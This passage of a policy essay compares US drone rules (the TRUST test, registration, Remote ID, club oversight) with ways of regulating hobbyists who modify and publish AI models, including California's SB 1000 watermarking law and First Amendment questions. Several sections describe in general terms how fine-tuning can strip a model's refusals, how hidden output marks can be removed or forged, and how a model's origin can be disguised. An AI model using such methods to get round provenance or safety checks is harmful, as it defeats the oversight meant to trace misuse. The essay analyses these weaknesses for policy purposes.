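Congress added a test requirement to the hobby exemption in 2018, and the FAA launched the test in June 2021 as The Recreational UAS Safety Test, or TRUST. FAA-approved organizations, including the Academy, offer it free online. Anyone who picks a wrong answer sees an explanation and tries again until every answer is right, so nobody who finishes can fail. The certificate never expires. Neither the FAA nor the organization that gave the test keeps a record of who passed, so anyone who loses the certificate has to take the test again.

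Uptake was slow at first. DroneXL (2022) reported 220,891 certificates by March 2022 and considered this far too few for a country with an estimated several million hobby drones. By November 2025 the total had reached 1,226,168. It grew by about 23,000 a month on average, while the FAA was registering roughly 5,000 to 6,000 new recreational owners a month.

The difference has several innocent explanations. Flyers with very light drones need the certificate but not the registration, many people had registered before the test existed, and some must have lost their certificates and taken the test twice. Some of the gap is probably illegal flying by people who took the test and never registered. People may also be more willing to take a free lesson that doesn't ask for their address than to fill in a form that does. The published totals don't show how much each explanation contributes.

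They also don't show whether registrants or test-takers fly more safely. Congress asked for an assessment of registration's effectiveness in 2018, and the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises government, delivered one in 2020 with 19 recommendations. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) accepted nine of them fully and three partly. The agency measures compliance by counting registrations, and it also counts investigations and penalties. Neither count provides information about people who haven't registered or about how registrants fly.

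Measuring the rule's effect would require the rate of dangerous flights before and after it, and the FAA has never known how many flights there are. The number of drones was also rising quickly in 2016 for other reasons. So the case for these duties is that they plausibly reach people who break the rules through ignorance, which the FAA believes is the great majority of offenders. That argument is fair, but someone who has never heard that hobby drones have rules has probably not heard of the test either.

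Enforcement does little to close the gap. The FAA told Congress in 2021 that it generally counsels people it finds flying unregistered and fines them only in serious cases, such as a flight near crowds or crewed aircraft. The support team that answered registrants' questions could not open or change their records. GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the FAA showed it a working interface for authorized users to look up registrations in January 2026, ten years after the registry opened.

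This kind of test would be easy to copy for AI. A model hub could ask people a few questions before they publish their first model, under the same rule that everyone eventually passes. The most useful thing to teach would be that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, which many amateurs may not know. The test would not stop anyone who removes refusals on purpose. But accidentally damaged models are just as permanent once published, so even a modest reduction in accidents has some value.

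### What clubs do for the regulator

Under the law, recreational flyers must follow the guidelines of a community-based organization but don't have to join one. The Academy therefore writes safety rules for non-members as well as members. It also provides its members with instructors, flying sites, insurance and contact with other flyers who will notice if someone behaves badly. When the court struck down registration in 2017, the Academy welcomed the ruling, said that its members had registered with it for decades, and argued that a community programme managed hobbyists better than a federal one.

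European law gives clubs a more formal role in oversight. Under Article 16 of the EU's 2019 drone regulation, a national aviation authority may give a model-aircraft club its own authorization, which can let members exceed some of the limits that apply to everyone else. In return, the club must make sure its members know the authorization's conditions and help them become competent. If it learns that a member has broken the conditions, it must act and, if necessary, tell the authority. It can also register members on their behalf. An American club can expel a reckless flyer, but the hobby exemption doesn't require it to report one.

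The US comes closest to this arrangement with its FAA-recognized identification areas, approved sites where drones may fly without Remote ID. Only a recognized community-based organization or an educational institution can apply for one. The FAA can turn a site down over risks to other aircraft, people on the ground or sensitive buildings. Approval lasts 48 months and is renewable. Flyers must stay within the site and keep the aircraft in sight. Drones with built-in Remote ID must keep broadcasting even there, so the exemption mostly benefits people who fly older or home-built aircraft.

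The FAA reported 2,655 of these areas at the end of 2025. Earlier that year the Academy counted about 1,900 at its own clubs, 140 under other hobby organizations and 470 at schools, colleges and similar institutions. Another 120 Academy clubs fly under a separate Remote ID exemption for their sites. The FAA's public map shows the recognized areas but not these 120 clubs' fields, so an officer who relies on it could mistake a lawful field for an illegal one.

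The arrangement makes sense for the people it covers. A club field has a known, fixed location and someone responsible for it, so the regulator loses little by not knowing which model glider is flying there.

### The flyers whom clubs never reached

The FAA surveys registered operators each year, and its preliminary results for 2025 separate two hobbies that the law treats as one. Of the recreational respondents who described themselves, 71% flew drones but not model aircraft, 17% flew model aircraft but not drones, and 10% flew both. Their habits have little in common:

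| Averages for 2025 | Model aircraft only | Drones only |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft owned | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Flights in the year | 143 | 26 |
| Flights at a flying site | 120 | 3 |
| Minutes per flight | 9 | 18 |

The model-aircraft group made about five in six of its flights at flying sites, while the drone group made roughly one in nine there. Three quarters of recreational respondents who flew that year did most of their flying elsewhere. The survey probably overstates how organized the hobby is, because it went only to people on the register and fewer than a quarter of the hobbyists who received it replied.

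Even if all of the Academy's 89,000 adult and senior members were registered with the FAA, they would make up only about a quarter of registered hobbyists. The schools' 470 sites reach some people whom clubs miss. But someone who buys a camera drone for a holiday has no use for a model-plane field, and a drone that already broadcasts its identity does not need to fly in an identification area.

Clubs never had much to offer people who bought quadcopters, which can fly in almost any open space. A large model aeroplane needs a long strip of mown grass, and joining a club is the easiest way to get one. Clubs can pass on rules because people want what the club has, so it would be useful to look for groups that have something amateur AI modifiers want.

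### The model hub as registry and club

Nearly every modifier wants an audience, and a model hub provides one. Hugging Face, the largest hub, already has most of the parts of a registry. Each of its more than two million public models belongs to a named account and has a date and a description page. Publishers can state which base model theirs came from, and whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The hub uses these declarations to draw a family tree for each base model, and the FAA has no record of home-built drones that is as informative.

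But the declarations are voluntary, so a publisher with something to hide can leave the field blank. Many publishers just don't bother to fill it in, which is partly why counts of Qwen's descendants vary so much. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues traced had no model card.

A model hub can check registration details more easily than the FAA can. The FAA cannot tell from a web form whether an address is real, but a hub holds both the new model and its likely parent, and fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. Software could compare the two files to fill in a missing parent or flag a false one. This would work well for ordinary fine-tunes but much less well for a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two would share no weights.

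Accounts are weaker evidence than files, because anyone with an email address can open one on Hugging Face under an invented name. The hub has no more reason than the FAA to believe the name is real. A pseudonym is still somewhat useful to a regulator, because a person with a reputation and thousands of followers under one name has something to lose.

Hubs, like clubs, have rules. Hugging Face's content policy forbids, among other things, sexual material involving children and sexual images made without the subject's consent. The hub also lets publishers gate a model, so that people must log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. Publishers can choose to approve each request by hand. Meta has gated its Llama models for years. But gating only restricts downloads from the publisher's own page. Once someone with access posts an ungated copy, others can download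 it without asking, and ungated copies of Llama have long been available on Hugging Face.

Another hub, Civitai, lets hobbyists share image models and adapters, and many of the adapters reproduced a particular real person's face. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai adopted a stricter rule that banned models and images of real people. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them.

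A flying club that expels a member has much the same problem, since the member can still fly in a park. But the member can take only one aircraft there at a time, whereas Civitai's users moved a whole collection in a few weeks. The ban probably still had some effect, because Civitai was where casual users looked for such models, and a person who wanted to make a fake image of a classmate now had to find out where the collection had gone. The pressure for the ban also came from payment companies, which governments had not asked to regulate AI models. Liability insurance plays a somewhat similar part in model flying, because the Academy's insurance for members gives it a reason to care about accidents.

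Insurance would be hard to apply to modified AI models. If a model plane damages a car, it is easy to identify the plane and estimate the repair cost. A victim of fraud usually cannot tell which AI model wrote the message, let alone who modified it, and an insurer would struggle to price that risk.

Approved places would work for AI models only for some purposes. An identification area works because the drones stay inside it. The nearest equivalent for models would be a secure computing service where researchers could make and test dangerous modifications but could not take the weights out. That could suit universities, which together with other educational institutions already hold 470 flying areas. If hobbyists' duties began only when they published a model, home would be their approved place, but a single upload would cross that boundary, which makes it much easier to cross than the edge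 of a club field.

### Registering people or registering files

The FAA registers each of a company's drones separately, but for hobbyists it registers the person. A regulator of modified AI models could likewise register either each model or the person who modifies it, and each option would fail in a different way.

Model files are hard to register because they are so easy to change. A file is usually identified by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. A hobbyist who releases a fine-tuned model along with six quantized versions has made seven files with seven codes. Anyone who downloads one can easily alter it and have a file that isn't in any register. A drone keeps its serial number when its propeller is replaced, so the FAA can use that number to follow the aircraft for years.

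Registering the people who publish models is simpler than registering each file, and the register would be much smaller. The FAA emails registered drone owners about renewals and rule changes. Similarly, if a popular base model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, a hub with good records of publishers and model lineage could write to everyone who had built on it. Some would then fix or withdraw their versions, although copies already downloaded would not change.

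Such a register would not identify serious wrongdoers, because people who mean harm would not register. Objectors to the FAA's 1990 proposals predicted the same of pilots. The drone registry has continued despite this weakness, but the same rate of evasion does more harm with models, because an unregistered model stays in circulation.

Rupprecht Law's lawyer argued that drone registration makes sense only at the point of sale, with the seller responsible for it. In 2017, a few days after the court struck down the federal rule, the manufacturer DJI announced a similar system in which customers would have to register with the company before their drones would work fully, according to Kelley Drye. For a model, the equivalent of the sale is the upload. A hub could check the identity of people who publish certain kinds of model, such as those trained on pathogen data, and let everyone else use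 a pseudonym. There are few large hubs, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with, and California has already given them a duty concerning hidden marks in AI output. The Civitai episode suggests that if one hub checks identities and another doesn't, publishers will move.

### Whether a duty to register burdens speech

*Taylor v. Huerta*, the one successful court challenge to the drone registry, depended on the wording of a statute, and Congress restored the registration requirement by passing another. A duty to register before publishing model weights might be harder to defend than a rule about flying, which governs conduct. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing, and American courts distrust rules that make people get the government's permission first.

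Courts distrust even mild permit requirements for speech. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's requirement that people fill in a registration form at the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free and the village issued it routinely. Requiring people who publish modified models to get a $5 registration number would look rather similar, if weights count as speech.

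The argument that the First Amendment protects AI models starts from cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department refused permission under its export rules. He sued, and a federal appeals panel held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expression protected by the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding. Two other appeals courts have since protected source code too, but one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

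Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights generally fall outside First Amendment protection. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads weights that way. Even an expert can find out what the billions of numbers do only by running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein also borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who notes that handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't turn the padlock into speech. Rozenshtein allows that limiting the distribution of weights might violate the rights of people who need a model to express themselves, much as a ban on selling a video game would, but he thinks this rarely matters because most people use models through a company's servers.

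That last step is weakest for the people a modifier registry would cover. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA run models at home because company-hosted models refuse to help with what they want to write, or could change overnight. For them, access to a chatbot is a poor substitute for having the weights.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended California's SB 1047 in 2024, accepts that tools for expression get some First Amendment protection, but a weaker kind. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, which means a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than that interest requires. Preventing mass casualties easily counts as important. The article also argues that a general model's output is nobody's message, since its makers design it to produce almost any content.

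This argument is persuasive for the large models that SB 1047 covered, but less so for hobbyists' models. Someone who fine-tunes a model on chosen writings to give it a particular political or literary voice has shaped what it expresses, and might reasonably claim to be its author. The government also has less interest in regulating models that are less dangerous. Requiring everyone who publishes a fine-tune to register would burden thousands of harmless people for a small gain in safety, and courts applying intermediate scrutiny look for that kind of mismatch. A registration duty limited to models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

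Another article in Lawfare would give language models stronger protection. It argues that, as models of expressive activity, they have a clear claim to count as pure speech, though it admits that the point is contestable. Rules about them would then face strict scrutiny, a test most laws fail, in which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a related case about what models produce, based largely on the public's right to receive information. That argument is safer than one about weights, but it doesn't settle whether a state may ask a publisher to register a file.

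No court has decided whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. Courts have set out such protections for other kinds of licensing since *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The official must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Registration that officials cannot refuse would need fewer of these protections than a licence, and a duty to notify the government within, say, ten days after publication would be even easier to defend.

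Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Existing US export rules also have a gap, because they exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely. An essay in the Harvard Law Review traces this exemption to First Amendment values. Someone who modifies a model and posts it for anyone to download may well be exempt.

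The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. Hugging Face could demand identification from some publishers without raising a constitutional question, just as the Academy can set conditions for using its members' fields. If a state ordered the hub to do so, that would raise the question again, possibly in a harder form, because the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about what to carry can also be speech. A register that a hub runs by choice avoids these difficulties, but the hub can abandon it as soon as publishers start to leave.

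## Remote ID for drones and hidden marks in AI output

Remote ID uses a short-range radio signal to identify a drone in the air, where nobody can read its registration number. People nearby can read the signal with a phone app, and the FAA can match the number in it with a registered owner. The agency compares the signal to a digital licence plate.

A modified AI model running on a home computer doesn't broadcast a signal the way a drone with Remote ID does, but the images, video and audio it makes often travel widely. Since August 2026, California has required the makers of some AI systems to hide machine-readable information, called a latent disclosure, in these files. In September the state extended this requirement to people who publish small models, including hobbyists.

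### What a drone broadcasts

When the FAA (2021) published its final rule that January, it gave operators three ways to comply. One is to fly a drone with Remote ID built in. From take-off to shutdown, the drone must broadcast:

- a unique identifier, either its serial number or a temporary code called a session ID
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, which is in practice the operator's position
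- a time mark
- an emergency status, which warns of problems such as a low battery

Operators of drones without built-in Remote ID can attach a broadcast module, a small separate transmitter. The module sends its own serial number and gives the take-off point instead of the operator's current position. It doesn't send an emergency status, and the operator must keep the drone in sight. Their other option is to fly without a signal at an approved site, which the FAA calls a recognized identification area.

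Operators may not switch off the Remote ID signal, and must land as soon as practicable if it fails. Flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure do not need it. GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes session IDs as a future option, so in practice a drone sends the same serial number on every flight.

The signal lets members of the public find out where an operator is standing, but not who the operator is. The owner's name and contact details are in the FAA's registration database, and the Privacy Act limits who can see them. Until September 2023 the FAA could routinely share these details with other agencies only for its own enforcement work. It then widened the policy to let government agencies at any level receive them when investigating a possible violation of a law they enforce.

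### The internet requirement that the FAA dropped

The FAA's December 2019 proposal was much more demanding. Drones would have had to send their information over the internet to private companies, which would log it for the FAA, and operators would have needed a subscription. Simpler drones could have relied on the internet alone, but only within 400 feet of the operator. Anyone flying an older model aircraft would have had little choice but to buy a new one or keep to an approved site.

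The FAA received about 53,000 comments on its proposal. In the final rule, it admitted that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties of the internet requirement, and it dropped both the requirement and the subscription. It also let hobbyists keep old aircraft by adding a module, and made it easier to qualify for the home-built exemption from the manufacturers' rules. Home builders must still attach a module or fly at an approved site.

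Hobbyists probably deserve much of the credit, though companies commented too. Some commercial operators lost the networked Remote ID they wanted. They told GAO that managing drone traffic over long distances requires live data over a network, and that a local radio signal is not enough. The FAA had expected the industry to develop a networked version voluntarily, but a commercial drone group said companies were generally unwilling to build one alongside the required broadcast. According to GAO, the FAA was still promising in May 2026 that a forthcoming rule on long-distance flights would settle the matter.

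### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned the drone shop RaceDayQuads, sued to overturn the rule. He accepted Remote ID for genuine safety concerns, but argued that this version let the government track every drone pilot without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Three D.C. Circuit judges ruled against him in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022).

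Brennan wanted the court to strike down the whole rule, so he had to show that it could never be applied lawfully. Judge Pillard saw little that was private in an outdoor flight that any onlooker can watch. The rule required people to install a transmitter but did not require the police to monitor it. The signal reached only about a mile, by Brennan's own estimate, and the average hobbyist flew seven times a month, for a total of 94 minutes. In the cases Brennan relied on, by contrast, the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations or followed a car by satellite for 28 days.

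The FAA's decision to drop the internet requirement helped it in court. Pillard noted that the final rule had abandoned the plan for private companies to log flights, and that the FAA did not plan to store the data itself. She also relied on the limits on who could connect a serial number to a name.

Some of this support has since weakened. The FAA widened access to owners' names a year after the ruling, after first publishing a notice as the court required. In an FAA-funded study, researchers logged more than 6,000 flights and followed individual drones from month to month by serial number, showing that anyone with enough receivers can build the kind of record the FAA said it would not keep. The researchers did not need owners' names, but a police force with similar receivers could now request them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows pilots to challenge particular uses of the data later.

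### Police who could not use the signal

Drone operators had to comply with the Remote ID rule from 16 September 2023. The day before, the FAA announced that it might not penalize violations until 16 March 2024, because many operators would find it difficult or impossible to comply in time. ASDNews (2024) reported a test by SkySafe, a drone-detection company, shortly before the new date. SkySafe rated DJI's drones "Minor Issues", Autel's "Major Flaws" and those of three other brands "Not Compliant". One drone sold with built-in Remote ID sent no signal at all. SkySafe had an interest in the result because it sells services that depend on the signal, but the FAA's delay also suggests that the market was not ready.

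GAO found that local, state and tribal police knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had given them no guidance on how to use it. To find a drone's owner from its serial number, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. The agents usually replied within 48 hours, while the average hobby flight in the court's figures lasted 13 minutes. One big-city police department had expected to search the database itself.

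The signal shows where the operator is, or at least where the drone took off, so an officer close enough to receive it can walk over and ask about the flight without knowing the owner's name. Position is therefore the most useful field for stopping a flight in progress, while the serial number helps more with investigations afterwards.

The FAA's lookup interface was ready by January 2026. That March, about two and a half years after drones had to start broadcasting, the agency showed police an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby, giving them a practical way to identify owners. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to finish its own app in August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open. The Justice Department chose not to join the interface and has no direct access to the FAA's drone records.

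### How many drones broadcast, and how many signals are false

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) is the best field study so far. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, placed Remote ID receivers near airports, mainly in Indiana and Florida, and collected data from November 2023 to November 2024. The receivers also recorded the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

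McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, reported that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. The receivers worked reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten. The compliance figures are rough because a receiver cannot detect a silent drone. Researchers have to compare the drones they detect with some other count, such as registrations, so an owner who did not fly near a receiver that year would look like a violator. The FAA was also not fully enforcing the rule during the first four months covered by the data.

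ASSURE's follow-up for 2025 found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones its receivers detected, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. The most common model, at 19%, was the Mini 4 Pro, which hobbyists may fly without Remote ID because it weighs less than 250 grams. Some of these flights were probably commercial, and commercial flyers need Remote ID at any weight. Still, compliance seems to depend heavily on one manufacturer's decision to build the signal in. Home-built drones hardly appear in the data. Their owners may fly at approved sites, fly without a signal, or be few, and the data don't show which.

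Even incomplete data is useful to a regulator that has never known how many drone flights there are. The 2025 follow-up found that only 5.3% of operations were above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly, but 58% exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps of the airspace around airports. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* reports that data quality remains a problem.

*TBRD* (2025) explains that Remote ID messages carry no authentication, so a receiver cannot tell a genuine one from a forgery. Someone could use cheap, widely available tools to record a real drone's signal and replay it near a restricted area, setting off an alarm or framing an innocent pilot. The FAA wanted a simple, open signal that every phone could read, and authentication would complicate it.

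Forgery has partial remedies. With about a dozen receivers, investigators can check whether a signal comes from the position it reports, though only over a few hundred metres. *TBRD* takes its name from TESLA, a method in which the sender attaches a code to each message and reveals the key to that code a little later, when it is too late for a forger to use it. Genuine signals can also be inaccurate. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* tested several modules in flight and found that their performance differed from the makers' specifications.

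### California's hidden marks, field by field

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The Act covered systems with more than a million monthly users that generate images, video or audio. It did not cover text, so most of the language models that hobbyists modify are unaffected. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and eight weeks later the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect. CalMatters (2026) publishes the enacted text.

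| | Remote ID, built in | Latent disclosure under SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number | A "unique identifier", which the law does not explain |
| Maker | No separate field | Name of the provider |
| Product | No separate field | Name and version of the AI system |
| Time | Time mark throughout the flight | Time and date the system created or altered the content |
| Position | Drone and operator | None |
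| Status | Emergency status | Whether the system created or altered the content; from 2029, whether it is mainly assistive technology |
| Duration | Take-off to shutdown | Permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible |
| Who can read it | Anyone in range with a suitable app | Anyone with a free verification tool |
| Link to the user | FAA database | None |

The last row shows the largest difference. Remote ID leads to the person using the drone, while a latent disclosure leads to the person who made the AI model. Suppose a teenager uses a hobbyist's modified model to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, and the mark survives. It would contain the hobbyist's name and the model's version, but nothing about the teenager. California intended this result. Its law bars the verification tool from revealing a person's information in a file without their consent, and bars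 providers from demanding more personal details from users than the law requires.

The law does not say whether a pseudonym satisfies the duty to include a name, which could be awkward for hobbyists who publish under one. A drone owner's name stays in a government database, but the modifier's name, or at least a link to it, would be in every picture the model makes.

A missing Remote ID signal is also stronger evidence of a problem than a missing mark on an image. If an officer sees a large quadcopter over a stadium and receives no signal, something is probably wrong. A picture without a mark may come from a modified AI model, but nearly every genuine photograph lacks one too. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) partly addresses this by requiring new cameras and phones sold in the state from 2028 to mark what they record by default, as far as technically feasible.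 But unmarked photographs from older devices will remain common for years.

The same bill avoids the FAA's mistake of requiring a signal long before the police could read it. From January 2027, five months after the first marks are required, large social media platforms and search engines must detect marks that follow widely adopted standards, show users what they contain, and not knowingly remove them.

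### SB 1000 and the small publisher

SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold. The Act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and posts it on a model hub appears to fit this definition, but one who keeps the model on a home computer does not. The duty therefore begins at publication, when a modified model starts to affect other people.

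In 2021 the FAA widened its Remote ID exemption for home-built drones, but California has no category for home-made AI systems. A violator owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, so a hobbyist who left an image model online for 30 days without marking its output could in theory owe $150,000. Only the attorney general and city and county lawyers can sue, and they may well pursue larger violators first.

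The law requires a provider to offer a free tool for checking marks, but makes compliance easier by letting the provider direct users to someone else's. The link must be easy to find in the system's user interface. It is unclear how this applies to hobbyists who publish only weights, because a file of weights has no interface. Many hobbyists share adapters instead of whole models. An adapter cannot generate anything by itself, and the law does not say whether it counts as a system.

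Hobbyists who start from a base model that already marks its output may only need to leave the marking in place. Drone manufacturers likewise handle most of Remote ID for their customers. By building in marking, the developers of a few popular image models, and of the programs people use to run them, could make most hobbyists compliant without any effort from them.

### The argument over open-source licences

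The Act also covers people who modify a system they license from someone else. A provider must tell licensees about their duties. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee of the violation. A licensee who receives the notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, or does not reply, the provider must inform the attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor what licensees do.

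An earlier draft required the provider to end the licence within 72 hours and the licensee to stop using every copy. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's mid-June analysis of the bill, listed no opponents. Within about two weeks, GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes.

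The coalition objected that open-source licences are permanent. People build on shared code because its author cannot later withdraw permission, and a law forcing authors to do so would make every project that depends on the code less secure. It also argued that the requirement was unnecessary, since the Act already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. The coalition preferred the approach in the EU's code of practice on AI transparency, under which an open-source developer only has to give downstream users guidance on good practice.

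The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, disagreed. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called the objection sophistry. He pointed out that the companies had not named a single system that the law would block, and argued that no widely used AI service is free software. He wrote that permissive licences such as MIT cannot be revoked but let distributors add conditions. The GPL, a licence that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, already bars distribution by anyone who cannot obey both the licence and the law.

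Kühn is right that the licences can accommodate legal duties. His claim about free software is less convincing for the companies that signed, because he mainly describes chatbots that run on company servers, but Black Forest Labs publishes image models for download, some under the permissive Apache licence. Even if he were right about the law, the practical difficulty would remain. A publisher can add conditions to future copies, but people who already have the file received it without them.

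The final text met the coalition's main demand, since a provider may now send a notice and leave the licence in place. But it goes further than the EU's guidance, because a licensee who ignores the notice must stop using the system, whatever the licence permits. The state has in effect sensibly moved the obligation from the licence into the law. TechNet, a technology trade group, had asked for licensees to be directly responsible so that developers would not have to police them. The law does make licensees responsible, but developers must still pass on notices and report people who ignore them. It also omits the exemption for business customers that TechNet wanted. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued unsuccessfully for keeping optional visible labels.

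For open weights, these steps will rarely begin. Most modifiers never contact the original developer, and it is unclear whether a pseudonymous hub account makes someone "identifiable". If a complaint reaches the developer and both sides use all the time they are allowed, a week passes before the attorney general is told. Anyone can copy the modified model during that week, and the notice applies only to the licensee who changed it.

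### Hosting platforms and what is feasible

From 1 January 2027 a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. The rule comes from the 2025 bill. SB 1000 left it unchanged but widened its reach by removing the user threshold. The rule would have applied only to the few downloadable systems with more than a million monthly users. It now applies to any image, video or audio generator that people in California can download, including hobbyists' versions. It covers platforms of any size, from Hugging Face to a university that hosts model files.

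The word "knowingly" matters because a hub would have to remove only the unmarked models it knows about. Testing every image model would soon reveal thousands of them, whereas a hub that didn't test would know only about those people reported. A cautious hub might require publishers to declare that their models mark their output, or block some downloads in California. A declaration would take little effort, but it would be no more reliable than the optional fields in which publishers already name their base models.

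SB 1000 requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only where "technically feasible". Nobody knows how to make a mark that survives when a determined user controls the model's weights. The law could therefore require open-weight publishers only to do what they can, such as shipping software that marks pictures by default. Or it could bar publishers from claiming infeasibility if they chose a form of release that makes a durable mark impossible. That reading would come close to banning open image models.

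The milder reading is more likely, because the Act's rules for licensees who modify a system and for websites that offer weights for download would make little sense if nobody could lawfully publish weights. But a hobbyist is unlikely to be excused because of cost. The 2024 version required the information in a mark only where it was technically feasible "and reasonable", and SB 1000 dropped the second condition. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) advises companies that already complied with the old Act to review their measures. Small publishers have more to learn than those companies do.

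### Whether the marks survive

A system can mark a picture by attaching a record to the file or by slightly changing its pixels in a pattern that people don't notice. A digital signature can make an attached record hard to forge, but a screenshot still leaves the record behind. A pattern in the pixels travels with the picture, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can strip such marks fairly easily.

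Designers can make a hidden pattern tougher, but they have to accept more false alarms. Suppose a system hides a code of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in every picture. In a picture without a mark, each bit that the detector reads will match the code by luck half the time. Compression damages some bits in marked pictures, so the detector must tolerate errors. If it accepts up to e wrong bits, the chance that it wrongly identifies an unmarked picture is:

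[C(48,0) + C(48,1) + … + C(48,e)] / 2^48

Here C(48,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. The chance of a false match is about one in 3.2 million if the detector accepts seven errors and about one in 2,800 if it accepts twelve. A platform that checked 100 million genuine pictures a day would wrongly label about 31 of them in the first case and about 36,000 in the second. A longer code would lower both error rates, but hiding more bits makes the pattern either more visible or more fragile. Someone who wants to remove the mark needs to damage only slightly more bits than the detector accepts.

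People can also forge marks. The committee gives the example of someone who feeds a real photograph into an AI system and gets it back almost unchanged except for the mark. A politician could use this to make genuine evidence look fake, much as someone could replay a Remote ID signal to frame an innocent pilot. SB 1000's new field may help a little, since the mark must show whether the system created or altered the picture.

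With open-weight models, the greater threat to marks is that users can change the model. Often a separate piece of software adds the mark after the model has made the picture, and anyone who runs the model at home can delete that step. A developer can instead train the mark into the model. Many image generators produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder turns into pixels, and a developer can train the decoder to mark every picture. Deleting a line of code then no longer removes the mark. But a more skilled user can replace the decoder with an unmarked one or retrain it on ordinary pictures, and normal fine-tuning may damage the mark by accident. Once one person has published a version that doesn't add the mark, others can download it.

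A drone owner can unplug a Remote ID module as easily as a user can remove the mark from an image model, but the owner must then fly in public without a signal, while the user's pictures look like any other unmarked files. California's law will therefore probably work best on people who never think about marks, including many careless ones. SB 1000's sponsor conceded that some marking methods are not yet robust against deliberate attack or ordinary file changes.

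### Tracing a modified model to its base

Investigators may want to know which model a suspicious service runs, whether or not its output is marked. If they have the weights, they can compare the file with known base models. If they can only send prompts to the service, they can give the same few thousand prompts to it and to a known base model, then check whether the two choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do.

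This comparison works because a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's behavior, but the results can be misleading. Models from different companies that were trained on similar text will also give many of the same answers. A model trained on another model's answers may look like a fine-tuned version of it, and a merged model may resemble several others. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can train it further until the resemblance fades.

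Searching a larger collection also produces more false matches. If a test wrongly reports a family link between unrelated models 1% of the time, comparing one service with 1,000 base models will produce about ten false matches. Keeping the chance of any false match near 1% would require a false-match rate of about 0.001% per comparison, and a test that strict would miss more real links.

Tracing could help a hub check what its publishers declare, but it is much less useful for identifying a culprit. If investigators found that a fraud gang's chatbot was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, they would still have more than 150,000 published derivatives to consider, plus an uncounted number of private ones.

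## Limits built into the product and bans on foreign suppliers

Remote ID and hidden marks help trace misuse after it happens. A manufacturer can act earlier by selling a product that will not do certain things, whatever its owner wants. DJI did this with drones for more than a decade, and AI developers attempt it with safeguards. A government that distrusts the manufacturer can also keep its products out of the country. Both measures rely on a company or customs officer controlling what reaches the user, and open weights weaken that control.

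### DJI's no-fly zones

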